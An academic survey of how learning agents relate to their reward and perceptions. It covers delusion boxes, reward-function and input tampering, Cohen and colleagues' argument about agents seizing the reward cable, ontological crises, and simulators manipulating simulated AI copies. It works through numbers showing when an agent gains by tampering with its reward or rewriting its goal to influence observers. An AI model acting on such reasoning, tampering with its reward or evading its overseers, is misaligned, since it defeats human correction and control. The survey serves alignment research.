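In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that a reward-seeking agent will alter its environment to obtain rewards, whether or not it achieves what its designers wanted. His alternative gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what the agent has observed. It maximises

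EU(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · Σ P(U | h′) · U(h′),

where the first sum covers possible histories h′ and the second covers the utility functions in the pool. If the agent is 80% sure that it should value paperclips and 20% sure that it should value staples, 100 paperclips score 80 and 150 staples score 30. A message from its designers can change these probabilities, but receiving messages is no longer the goal. The design still depends on how P(U | h′) treats evidence that the agent has arranged for itself. If a forged message counts as much as a real one, the agent can forge whichever message makes its task easiest.

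Hibbard kept a single utility function. The agent learns a model of the world and then averages utility over the model's internal states, most of which never appear directly in an observation. The model is the program that best explains the agent's history h, and it may include random choices. The agent picks the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q produces h, and the prior ρ(q) halves with every additional bit of length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

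Hibbard based the idea on his own experience. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he uses his model of them to judge that they are reasonably happy. When he watches a film, his observations are false in a sense, but he knows that films are make-believe, so he updates his model of a fictional world and not his model of the real one.

In one of his two worked examples, which is small enough to check by hand, the environment contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees s through an observation o, and at each step it bets on what s will be at the next step. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The agent can also switch on a delusion box that makes o display whatever the agent chooses.

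With the box off, the agent knows the next value of s at three steps out of four and guesses at the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it can't follow s, its bets are right half the time, and its average falls to 0.5. It leaves the box off. For comparison, suppose that a bet has to match the observation o instead of s. The agent can then set o to whatever it bet on at the previous step:

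| | Box off | Box on |
|---|---|---|
| Bet must match s | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Bet must match o | 0.875 | 1 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent never observes the variable it values, but infers it from two others that it does observe. There is a 1% chance at each step that the usual pattern breaks, so an agent that blinded itself would gradually lose track of the variable.

In both cases, the agent declines the box because the box would hide information it needs, not because it objects to false perceptions as such. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep observing. The same agent would also accept delusion in exchange for enough of what it values. If looking at false images for an hour meant the paperclip AI made 100 fewer paperclips, and someone offered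 it 1,000 real paperclips to do so, it should accept.

Hibbard proves that an agent of this kind won't later change its utility function to one that the box can satisfy, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. The last assumption is false for a simulated agent, because the simulator can read and write the agent's program.

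Hibbard is open about the limits of his method. He has two examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. Designers also can't know beforehand what the learned model will contain, so they have to write the utility function as a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the agent to find the matching part of its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. (What should happen to the goal when the model changes is a problem for the section on what counts as the valued thing inside a simulation.)

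Hibbard's agent has a further limit that matters particularly for simulations, because it uses only the most probable program, whereas the world-state agent defined earlier averages over all possible worlds. Suppose the best program for base reality has a probability of 60% and the best program for a simulation has 40%. Hibbard's agent then behaves as if it were certain it was in base reality, or in a simulation if the odds are reversed. An agent that averages would take both possibilities into account in either case.

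### Whether the distinction collapses

Hibbard answered the objection that an agent has only its sense data to go on, but the utility function he used is itself a function of the agent's history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it must be a function of the entire history, because the agent's model is too. Some critics add that reality itself can't be the input of a mathematical function, and conclude that valuing the external world is just a complicated way of valuing perceptions.

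The trouble with this conclusion is that almost nothing follows from calling something a function of histories. Dewey observed that every agent maximises some utility function of this type, such as one that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does what it in fact does and 0 to every other history. This is true of a program that plays chess and of one that always outputs the same digit, so we can't learn what an agent values from this description.

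What separates the two kinds of agent is how they rank actions whose perceptions are the same. As before, V(h) is the expected value of U(w) given the history h. Suppose that the paperclip AI is about to lose contact with the outside world permanently. It has one spool of wire and two buttons. The first sends the wire to a factory on a distant island, which has a 90% chance of turning it into 100 paperclips. The second drops the wire into the sea. After either choice, the AI will look at a blank screen for the rest of its existence. If no other paperclips are at stake, then

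V(h, island, blank screen) = 0.9 × 100 = 90,

V(h, sea, blank screen) = 0.

A utility function over perceptions assigns both futures the same value, so an agent that values perceptions has no preference between the buttons. An agent that values world states presses the first. It will never learn whether the factory worked, but that doesn't affect its calculation. V assigns the two histories different values because they contain different actions, and the agent has already learned where each button sends the wire.

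The critics are right that the agent applies its values to a model, and that it can be wrong about the world whenever the model is. Their objection also fully applies to one faulty design, an agent that chooses actions by the value it expects to compute later. Suppose a third button drops the wire into the sea, erases the AI's memory of this and inserts a memory of having pressed the island button. The AI will then compute V = 90. An agent with the faulty design is therefore indifferent between the island button and the third button, and it would prefer the third if the false memory were of a slightly better factory. An agent that uses its present beliefs gives the third button a value of 0, because it knows that the memory will be false.

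The problem doesn't arise in Hibbard's framework because the history is always a true record of what the agent did. By the law of total expectation, maximising V is equivalent to maximising U, but only if future estimates follow from true records. If an AI's memory is a file on a disk, its records aren't guaranteed to be true.

### Tampering with inputs and tampering with the reward function

In the memory example, an agent corrupts the evidence for its utility. An agent might also corrupt the utility function itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the two separately in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents with rewards, a program called the reward function usually takes in information about the state of the world and returns a number. Input tampering corrupts that information,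 as when an agent holds a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera. Reward function tampering changes the program, or the feedback that people use to correct it, as when an agent edits the code to count stones as diamonds. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a case of input tampering.

Everitt and colleagues' main example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but walking past the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

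A standard agent maximises the rewards it will receive, so it sets both payments to +1 and collects everything. In symbols, it maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Since the agent can influence Θ_t, it does. The first remedy, which goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, makes the agent judge all future states by the reward function it has at the moment of decision, k:

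Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

This removes the reason to raise future rewards, but the agent's behaviour still depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a correction would make it pursue diamonds later, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would keep its present reward function, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. In another design, which resembles Dewey's, the agent tries to maximise the reward function that the designers intended. It treats the user's input as evidence about that function, so it visits the user as soon as possible.

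Evaluating the future with its current reward function does not stop an agent from tampering with its inputs. If the reward function R counts the diamonds in a camera image, the agent can increase its reward without changing R by putting a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. To remove that incentive, the utility has to depend on the state of the world that the agent infers, as in Hibbard's construction. Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining their design principles can keep an agent from benefiting from tampering with either its reward function or its inputs.

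These conclusions require, among other things, that the reward function be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition is doubtful for any agent that deals with a simulator, because a simulator can usually read a copy's code. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An AI that expects a simulator to reward cooperative copies may therefore have a reason to rewrite its own goal, even though it has no wish to deceive itself.

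A simulator can tamper with a copy by showing it false images or by editing its utility function. False images leave the copy's goal in place, so it acts as the original would if it saw the same things. Editing the utility function gives the copy a different goal, which makes its behaviour poor evidence of how the original would act. A simulator who wants to deceive or test an AI therefore has reason to falsify its inputs instead.

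### Being deceived by someone else

An agent with no reason to falsify its own perceptions has no protection when somebody else does it.

Suppose a simulator wants the passcode to a real warehouse where the paperclip AI keeps 1,000 paperclips. The simulator runs a copy of the AI and shows it pictures of the warehouse on fire and a request from the fire brigade to broadcast the passcode over an open radio channel. The copy believes that thieves would hear the broadcast and take 100 paperclips, and that if there is a fire, the firefighters would save the other 900. Staying silent would keep all 1,000 if there is no fire and lose them all if there is. Broadcasting is therefore better if the copy thinks the probability of a fire is above 10%.

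Before it saw the pictures, the copy thought the chance of a fire was one in a thousand. Staying silent was then worth 999 paperclips and broadcasting 900. Suppose such pictures are 10,000 times as likely if there is a fire as if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 10:1, which is a probability of 91%:

| | Before the pictures | After the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 999 | 91 |
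| Broadcast the passcode | 900 | 900 |

The copy broadcasts the passcode, and the simulator uses it to empty the real warehouse. The AI gives up the passcode because it cares about real paperclips and has seen convincing evidence that they are in danger. It makes no error in its reasoning and does not value any perception for its own sake.

A more suspicious copy considers that the whole scene may be staged. Let s be its credence, after seeing the pictures, that it is in a simulation whose operator will take all 1,000 paperclips if it broadcasts and none if it doesn't. Broadcasting is then worth (1 − s) × 900, and silence is worth (1 − s) × 91 + s × 1,000. The copy stays silent only if s is above about 45%, so a copy that thinks it 40% likely that it is being tricked still gives up the passcode.

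The AI's suspicion is what protects it, and its goal only gives it a reason to be suspicious. A world-state agent will spend resources on checking its cameras because it loses paperclips when they are wrong. A perceptual agent has no such motive unless false images lower its reward. But inside a simulation, the simulator also computes the result of every check, so it can control any single observation. The copy can still reason about how common such simulations are likely to be, and it can look for inconsistencies that a careless or underfunded simulator failed to remove.

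The simulator does need some use for the copy's behaviour outside the simulation. If the passcode had stayed inside the computer, the real warehouse would have been safe and the AI would have lost nothing it values. A copy can do damage by revealing a secret or a useful design, or by showing the simulator how the original will act in a future situation.

### What an agent can learn from its reward

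The paperclip AI has a goal about the world because the example gives it one. Developers who train an agent with rewards don't specify its goal this way, and it isn't obvious that training would give it a goal about the world. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. They find that it can never separate "the message from the referent", that is, the reward from what it was supposed to indicate.

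Imagine a supervisor who watches an agent work and types a score between 0 and 1, which reaches the agent through a cable. The agent considers two hypotheses. On the first, the reward depends on how good the work is in the supervisor's eyes. On the second, it depends on the number that comes out of the cable. As long as the cable works, both predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule

P(work | data) / P(cable | data) = P(work) / P(cable).

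A million further rewards would not change this ratio. The agent can separate the hypotheses only by interfering with the cable, and the outcome of that test is known in advance because the agent records whatever arrives. If it sends itself a 1 while the supervisor types 0, the reward it receives is 1. The test always supports the hypothesis about the cable, and as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that".

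Even an agent that thinks the cable hypothesis unlikely may find the test worthwhile. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 per step by honest work. It expects a tampered cable to give 1 per step if the cable hypothesis is true, and 0 if it is false. Never testing is worth 800. If its credence in the cable hypothesis is p, testing once and then doing whatever works best is worth

p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 0.8 × 999,

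which is more than 800 once p exceeds about 0.4%.

These numbers depend on several assumptions, and a critic can reject each one separately. The agent has to think of the cable hypothesis, and its prior must not favour the other hypothesis so heavily that p stays below the threshold. It has to plan far enough ahead for the test to be worthwhile. The test must also sacrifice little reward. If a failed attempt lost the agent all its later reward, p would have to be above 80% instead. The agent also needs actions that reach the cable, and enough power to keep control of it once the supervisor notices.

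Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches that weaken one or more of these assumptions, and have concerns about each. A myopic agent plans only a short way ahead. An imitator copies people instead of pursuing reward. Quantilization makes an agent choose at random among fairly good actions rather than take the best one. Risk aversion makes an agent wary of gambles, and inverse reinforcement learning has it infer a goal from human behaviour. In an article on The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. That conclusion requires much more than the point about the cable, because it also depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone can stop it.

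A more basic criticism is that training with rewards may not produce an agent that seeks rewards at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, discusses this question and the analogy with evolution that is often drawn alongside it. During training, the reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the system, but the resulting system need not have any goal involving reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who reproduced, yet people happily use contraception. But people also take drugs that trigger pleasure without the achievements it once accompanied, so the analogy is only partly reassuring. Whether trained models pursue reward is an empirical question, and the section on how current models act covers the experiments.

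If the critics are right, Cohen and colleagues' prediction about behaviour fails, but the algebra about the two hypotheses still holds. Developers who see only how an agent behaves with an intact cable can't tell whether it values good work or high numbers. They can test it with a broken cable, but an agent that suspects a test may behave as they hope. A simulator has the same difficulty telling whether an AI is a perceptual agent or a world-state agent.

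Designs that learn a goal from human input don't avoid the problem either. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent needs a rule for how strongly each piece of input supports each possible goal. The agent can't learn this rule from the same data, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. Hibbard's designers also have to supply a specification, which may match more than they intended. If they specify paperclips with a set of photographs, a paperclip inside a simulation may fit the photographs as well as one in the outer world.

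## What counts as the valued thing inside a simulation

So far, the paperclip AI has given simulated paperclips a value of zero by assumption. A real system would need a rule that picks out paperclips in its model of the world, and its designers would probably have been thinking of metal ones in an ordinary factory. If the AI comes to believe that the factory may be a computation, it has to apply the rule to objects that nobody considered. Whether a simulator can threaten or reward the AI using only simulated paperclips depends on whether the rule counts them.

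### Carrying a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc, whose 2009 post separated goals about perceptions from goals about the world, described the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a better model in which its utility function no longer has anything to apply to. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

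AIXI never has this problem, because the possible sequences of perceptions stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that people want an agent to make.

He proposes a translation instead. Let φ be a function that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U₀ is the old utility function, the new one is

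U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r), summed over the old states r.

To find φ, de Blanc treats both models as simple machines. Each action moves the machine from one hidden state to another, and each state produces a perception. A good φ, together with a second function ψ that translates in the other direction, should let the agent use either model in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same perceptions. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise, and searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total.

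In his worked case, a robot believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search produced this φ:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
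| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as it should be. If the robot had instead wanted to be in the second cell from the left, the translation would have been less exact, and the middle cell of the longer corridor would now be worth about half as much as the second.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and needs too much computation for large models. His search also got stuck at several local optima, and the φ above is the best of ten runs.

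### Applying the method to a simulated copy

De Blanc's method gives a definite answer in a case small enough to check by hand, though he doesn't discuss simulations. In an AI's old model, a tray either holds a paperclip or is empty. The action Make puts a paperclip in the tray, Wait leaves the tray as it is, and a camera shows what is there. The AI wants the tray to hold a paperclip, and its designers meant a metal one.

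The AI now learns that it is a simulated copy. Its new model includes whether the simulator's computer has a paperclip stored in the simulated tray and whether a metal paperclip is lying on the simulator's desk in the outer world. Make affects only the stored paperclip, and the camera shows only that one. The desk has a metal paperclip on it half the time, at random, regardless of what the copy does.

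Only one φ predicts the camera perfectly, and it is the one that ignores the desk:

| New state | Translated as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stored paperclip, metal on the desk | Paperclip | 1 |
| Stored paperclip, bare desk | Paperclip | 1 |
| Empty tray, metal on the desk | No paperclip | 0 |
| Empty tray, bare desk | No paperclip | 0 |

This φ also predicts the effects of both actions without error if ψ treats the desk as a coin toss. The total mismatch is therefore zero, which no other φ can achieve.

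The copy now values the stored paperclip and places no value on the metal one, so the simulator controls everything the copy wants. This happens because de Blanc's method compares models only by what the agent's actions change and what its sensors report, and for a copy both are inside the simulation. The method avoids goals about perceptions, as de Blanc intended, since the copy cares about the tray and not the picture of it. But the method doesn't ensure that the goal still refers to metal paperclips.

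### Three readings of "paperclip"

The designers could have meant at least three things by "paperclip":

- bent metal in base reality (the metal reading);
- whatever plays the part of a paperclip at the agent's own level (the role reading);
- whatever causes the agent's perceptions of paperclips (the cause reading).

In an ordinary factory that is not a simulation, all three pick out the same objects, so no amount of good behaviour there would show which one an AI had acquired. They differ inside a simulation:

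| Reading | Value of paperclips in the simulation | Is switching it off a loss? | What the simulator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | None | No, unless the copy's work was adding metal in base reality | The copy's beliefs, and metal in the simulator's own world if that is base reality |
| Role | Full value to the copy | Yes, to the copy | The copy's beliefs, and the number of things it values |
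| Cause | Value lies in whatever produces the images, even a stored picture | Yes, if what produces the images stops with it | The copy's beliefs, the things it values, and what kind of thing those are |

Nelson's calculation C escaped this ambiguity because running it in a simulation is a way of running it.

Suppose a simulator demands that the AI leave its machines idle for a day, which would mean making 100 fewer paperclips. If a copy refuses, the simulator will delete the 1,000 paperclips in that copy's warehouse. In the earlier notation, G is 100. On the metal reading, L is 0, and no number of copies makes the AI comply. On the role reading, L is 1,000, so one copy is enough. If the AI gives the role reading a 5% chance of being correct and otherwise gives simulated paperclips no value, it complies when 0.05 × N × 1,000 exceeds 100, which requires at least three copies.

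The metal reading gives the most protection, but it is hard to specify. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that arrives at something like it by accident. The agent wants diamond, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The designers know nothing of nuclear physics and let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclei and quantum effects, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer built of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond outside the supposed simulation. A slight error in its definition of carbon has led it to ignore the diamonds around it, even though it is in base reality.

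Arbital notes that an agent which gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in them but assigns them all the same utility. Similarly, one AI might be certain it is not simulated, while another thinks it probably is but values only real metal. The two behave differently only when a copy could affect base reality. If somebody credibly offers metal in base reality, only the second AI has a reason to listen, and it must still allow that the simulator's world may be a simulation too. If it thinks this is 20% likely, an offer of 100 metal paperclips in the simulator's world is worth 80 to it.

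The role reading depends on which instance applies it, because "the agent's own level" is a different place for each one. The original wants metal paperclips and each copy wants computed ones, although they all run the same program with the same utility function. A copy that accepts the role reading has no reason to sacrifice its simulated warehouse for the original's real one, so the copies lose the solidarity that some of Nelson's critics relied on. If the reading instead counted anything that plays the part of a paperclip at any level, all instances would agree about which worlds are better. But if simulated paperclips took fewer resources to make than metal ones, the original would stop making metal ones and fill its computers with simulations.

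On the role reading, a simulated object counts as a paperclip only if it holds simulated sheets of paper together and stays in the drawer when no camera is pointed at it. A simulator that only plays a film of a warehouse therefore makes no paperclips on this reading. It does make them on the cause reading, because the film file causes the images.

The cause reading must also specify when the cause operates. If "paperclip" means whatever causes the AI's perceptions now, a simulator can change what the AI values by changing what produces the images. If it means the kind of thing that caused the images in training, the result depends on the copy's history. A copy duplicated from a working AI has memories that trace back to metal paperclips, so its goal is still about metal paperclips. A copy that the simulator has raised entirely in a simulation, as Nelson planned, has only ever seen images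 caused by computed paperclips. Neither copy can tell from the inside which history it has.

### Whether simulated objects are real

The philosopher David Chalmers defends something close to the role reading as the ordinary meaning of our words. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, he calls his view simulation realism, which holds that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. On this view, a table in a simulation is made of computation, much as a table elsewhere is made of atoms.

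In one argument, Chalmers holds that photons are whatever plays the photon role in physics. Physical theories describe how things are structured and interact, not what they are ultimately made of, so a theory is true of any computation with the right structure. Chalmers grants that something in our experience would be false in a simulation, such as the impression that space is a basic container for everything. But he thinks modern physics has already shown that impression to be false, and nobody concludes from this that the basketball player Michael Jordan isn't really over six feet tall.

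*Online Appendices for Reality+* considers the objection that a simulated person at a simulated desk isn't seeing a wooden desk, because there is no wooden desk. Chalmers answers that if simulation realism is right, the person does see a wooden desk. By the same reasoning, a simulated copy that reports 1,000 paperclips in its warehouse is not mistaken.

Christopher Peacocke doubts that something counts as space just because it plays the role of space. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Peacocke imagines a world with two dimensions of space, populated by sounds that can change pitch and that affect one another only when they are close in pitch. Pitch then does what a third dimension of space would do for motion and interaction, yet it seems wrong to call it a dimension of space. If Peacocke is right, a pattern in a computer could do everything that location does and still not be location,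 and a copy's "paperclips" might lack something that paperclips need.

Chalmers replies that the role of space also includes its effects on perception. If we discovered that what we had always perceived as height was really pitch, we would say that we had learned something about space, not that nothing had ever had a height. This seems right, but he concedes that the matter is less clear if pitch plays no part in spatial perception. The concession could matter for an AI, because the perceptual part of the role, as he describes it, concerns experiences, and an AI may have camera images without having any.

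Suppose Chalmers wins the argument completely. It still doesn't follow that the AI should value simulated paperclips. Let

U(w) = (metal paperclips in w) + k · (computed paperclips in w).

Under simulation realism, both physical and simulated paperclips can count as paperclips, but this doesn't determine how much an AI values one kind relative to the other. Similarly, a collector who wants only stamps printed before 1900 can accept that modern stamps are real. Chalmers defends the claim that life in a simulation can be good as a separate thesis. Realism removes the objection that such a life would be worthless because it is an illusion, but the claim still needs further argument.

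Simulation realism matters in practice for an AI that takes its goal from a word. If its designers told it to maximise "paperclips" and it defers to whatever that word means, a theory of meaning determines k. An AI whose designers gave it a chemical description of steel wire can ignore the dispute, provided it interprets "steel" as steel in base reality.

For some goals, it matters whether a simulation contains the valued thing at all. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, distinguishes a simulation that represents a process from one that realises it. He thinks experience may depend on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain. A computer that writes the right values to its memory represents those oscillations without having any. He explicitly presents his case against conscious software as a bet about neuroscience, and he sets aside whether simulated tables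 are real. An AI that wants minds to be happy would lose no happy minds when a simulator shuts down a city of simulated people if the bet is correct, but it could lose a great many if the bet is wrong.

Arbital argues more generally that redefining a valued category in terms of smaller parts requires value judgments. An AI that defines carbon by its chemistry and then discovers neutrons has to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, count. A simulated paperclip is a similar borderline case. Arbital proposes that the AI ask its programmers when the answer is unclear. This is a poor safeguard for a simulated copy, because the simulator also computes the programmers and can make them reply that simulated paperclips count.

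### Goals about the causes of perceptions

Designers who can't write down a description of steel wire will probably teach an AI by example. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a teacher who shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The teacher means that a cause of the pixels is a strawberry, but the AI may learn that a certain arrangement of pixels is a strawberry. It could then reach its goal by holding a picture in front of the webcam. According to Yudkowsky, a solution would have to demonstrate an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings and can fake its own inputs, but still learns the goal about the cause and pursues it.

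The proposal leaves open which cause the AI should learn. A strawberry reflects light, the light passes through a lens, and a chip turns it into numbers, so all three are causes of the pixels. In a simulation, the chain runs from the simulator's decision to a data structure that describes a strawberry, then to the program that draws it. "A cause of these pixels" could mean any link in either chain, and in the simulated one only the data structure resembles what the teacher had in mind.

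Arbital's *Environmental goals* presents the problem as a small test. An agent should put an apricot on a plate, and it receives a reward when an observer sees one there. At first the agent's actions are so limited that it can earn the reward only with a real apricot. Later it can do more, and it gains easier ways to earn the reward, such as making fake apricots or controlling the reward button. The agent should still produce real apricots, and should get better at it as its abilities grow.

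Arbital discusses two approaches. In one, the agent identifies the apricot as a hidden cause of its inputs while it is passive and can't interfere with them. In the other, trainers repeatedly give the agent new ways to cheat and send it an extra signal whenever it uses one. They later turn the signal off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid cheating in general.

The warning signal is closer to something developers could try, but it trains the agent only against its own interference, not a simulator's. In a remark on the page, Yudkowsky says he would expect an agent that had identified the cause to cope better if someone else began tampering with its reward button. That seems right for an agent that learned in the real world and met the tampering later. But the signal doesn't help an agent that learned inside a simulation, because the simulator can choose the causes even if the agent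 never interferes during training. Arbital also warns that distant superintelligences could exploit a goal defined by causes, but that argument concerns the manipulation of beliefs.

John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why even a clear specification might fail. He argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their models of the world, which are things they infer but never observe directly, such as trees or another person's happiness. But a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, Wentworth sees no obvious sense in which an AI could satisfy that wish.

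If an AI that tries to help people uses their model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things they value may not appear in it. Wentworth thinks some concepts do refer to real things. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth asks when a latent variable corresponds to something in the world and what that correspondence consists in, but answers neither question. For a simulated copy, "metal" might be like "tree" and refer to something real, in this case a computed pattern, or it might be like "ghost" and refer to nothing at the copy's level.

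A commenter on the Arbital page about diamonds thinks that the whole problem comes from a bad example. In the commenter's view, nobody would build an AI by writing a definition of diamond into a fixed model of physics, and whatever procedure first taught the AI a concept could teach it again under new physics. This is a fair criticism of hand-written definitions, and it makes an ordinary scientific discovery look much less dangerous. But if a copy reruns the procedure after learning that it is simulated, the procedure searches for whatever best fits the old examples, and the computed paperclips fit them perfectly.

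### Which concepts survive a change of model

More recent work asks when a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. One agent's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

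- mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂;
- redundancy: either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Temperature is an example of a natural latent. Any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the whole, and once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing about one part from the detailed state of a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any latent variable that the other agent could use to explain the connection between the observations. This is because whatever the observations have in common must pass through the other agent's variable, and Λ is something they have in common. They also prove that this guarantee requires Λ to be a natural latent, since the other agent might use X₁ itself as its explanation, and Λ is a function of X₁ only if X₁ reveals it.

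De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal about temperature when its model of physics changes. Even if the new quantum model doesn't contain the old model's atoms, the agent could still find the temperature in it, provided that both models make the same predictions about the gas.

The theorem also applies to the paperclip AI. Suppose two cameras each show exactly how many paperclips are in the warehouse, and their pictures are otherwise unrelated. The number of paperclips is then a natural latent. If the AI replaces its model of a real warehouse with a model of a simulated one that predicts the same pictures, it can always recover the number from the new model, but it will be the number of computed paperclips.

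Let B be whether the paperclips are metal or computed, which matters to an AI that values only metal ones. Suppose the AI gives each possibility 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. A perfect simulation sends the cameras the same pictures in either case, so neither camera reduces that uncertainty, and the redundancy error is the full bit, the largest it can be. The theorem allows for small errors, as in an example with two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where each batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. But the error for B is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

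Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls their result "a first answer" to whether models that predict the same things must share concepts. Levine also explains that an observer who already knows an agent's utility function can infer its world model from the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Without further assumptions, though, nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, because many combinations of utility function and world model produce the same choices.

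A simulator that wants to influence a copy faces this limit. Let q be the copy's credence that it is simulated and m the weight it gives to simulated paperclips. It complies with a threat when

q/(1 − q) × m × L > G.

A copy with q = 50% and m = 0.1 makes the same choices as one with q = 1/11 (about 9%) and m = 1. If either refuses, the simulator can't tell whether the copy doubts that it is in a simulation or cares little about what the simulation contains.

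## Changing an AI's beliefs by running many simulations: arguments from 2014

Nelson's plan depended on a promise that people would have to keep decades later. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a form of influence that needs no such promise, which he called anthropic capture. An AI may conclude by its own reasoning that it is probably in a simulation, even if nobody has ever run one, and then do whatever it expects the simulator to reward. Bostrom had in mind an AI that needs only modest resources to satisfy its goals. If it believes that simulated AIs in its position mostly get what they want by cooperating and lose it by trying to escape, it may cooperate even though it could take over the world.

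Bostrom presented anthropic capture as a possible way for developers to control an AI. But other parties could exploit the same reasoning, and their aims may be ones the developers would hate. An AI gives in to a threat when q/(1 − q) × m × L > G. Nelson's plan mostly concerned L, what a copy would lose, whereas anthropic capture raises q, the AI's credence that it is a copy.

### From "many copies exist" to "I am probably one"

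If a million copies of an AI exist and none can tell itself from the original, then by Elga's principle, q is a million out of a million and one. Weatherson objects to principles of this kind, but most philosophers who write on the subject accept them. It is harder to explain how an AI could know how many copies there are. Thomas (2024) points out in *Simulation Expectation* that anyone in a simulation has only ever seen the simulation. What a simulated AI has learned about computers and budgets may not hold in the outer world, so an AI's evidence that copies outnumber originals is good only if the AI is an original. As the AI becomes more confident that it is a copy, it has less reason to trust that evidence.

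Thomas writes about people, but his solution works equally well for an AI. He starts from the supposition that one is real, because ordinary evidence is then informative about base reality. He also needs only the expected ratio of copies to originals to be high, and this can be so even if the actual ratio is probably zero. In his example, if you are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody simulates anyone like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. For an AI with one original, the possibilities then have these relative weights:

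| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Real, and no copies exist | 9 |
| Real, and 100 copies exist | 1 |
| One of the 100 copies | 100 |

The odds of being a copy are 100 to 10, so q is about 91%. Thomas proves that the odds are always at least as high as the expected ratio, as long as the number of people or AIs in question is finite.

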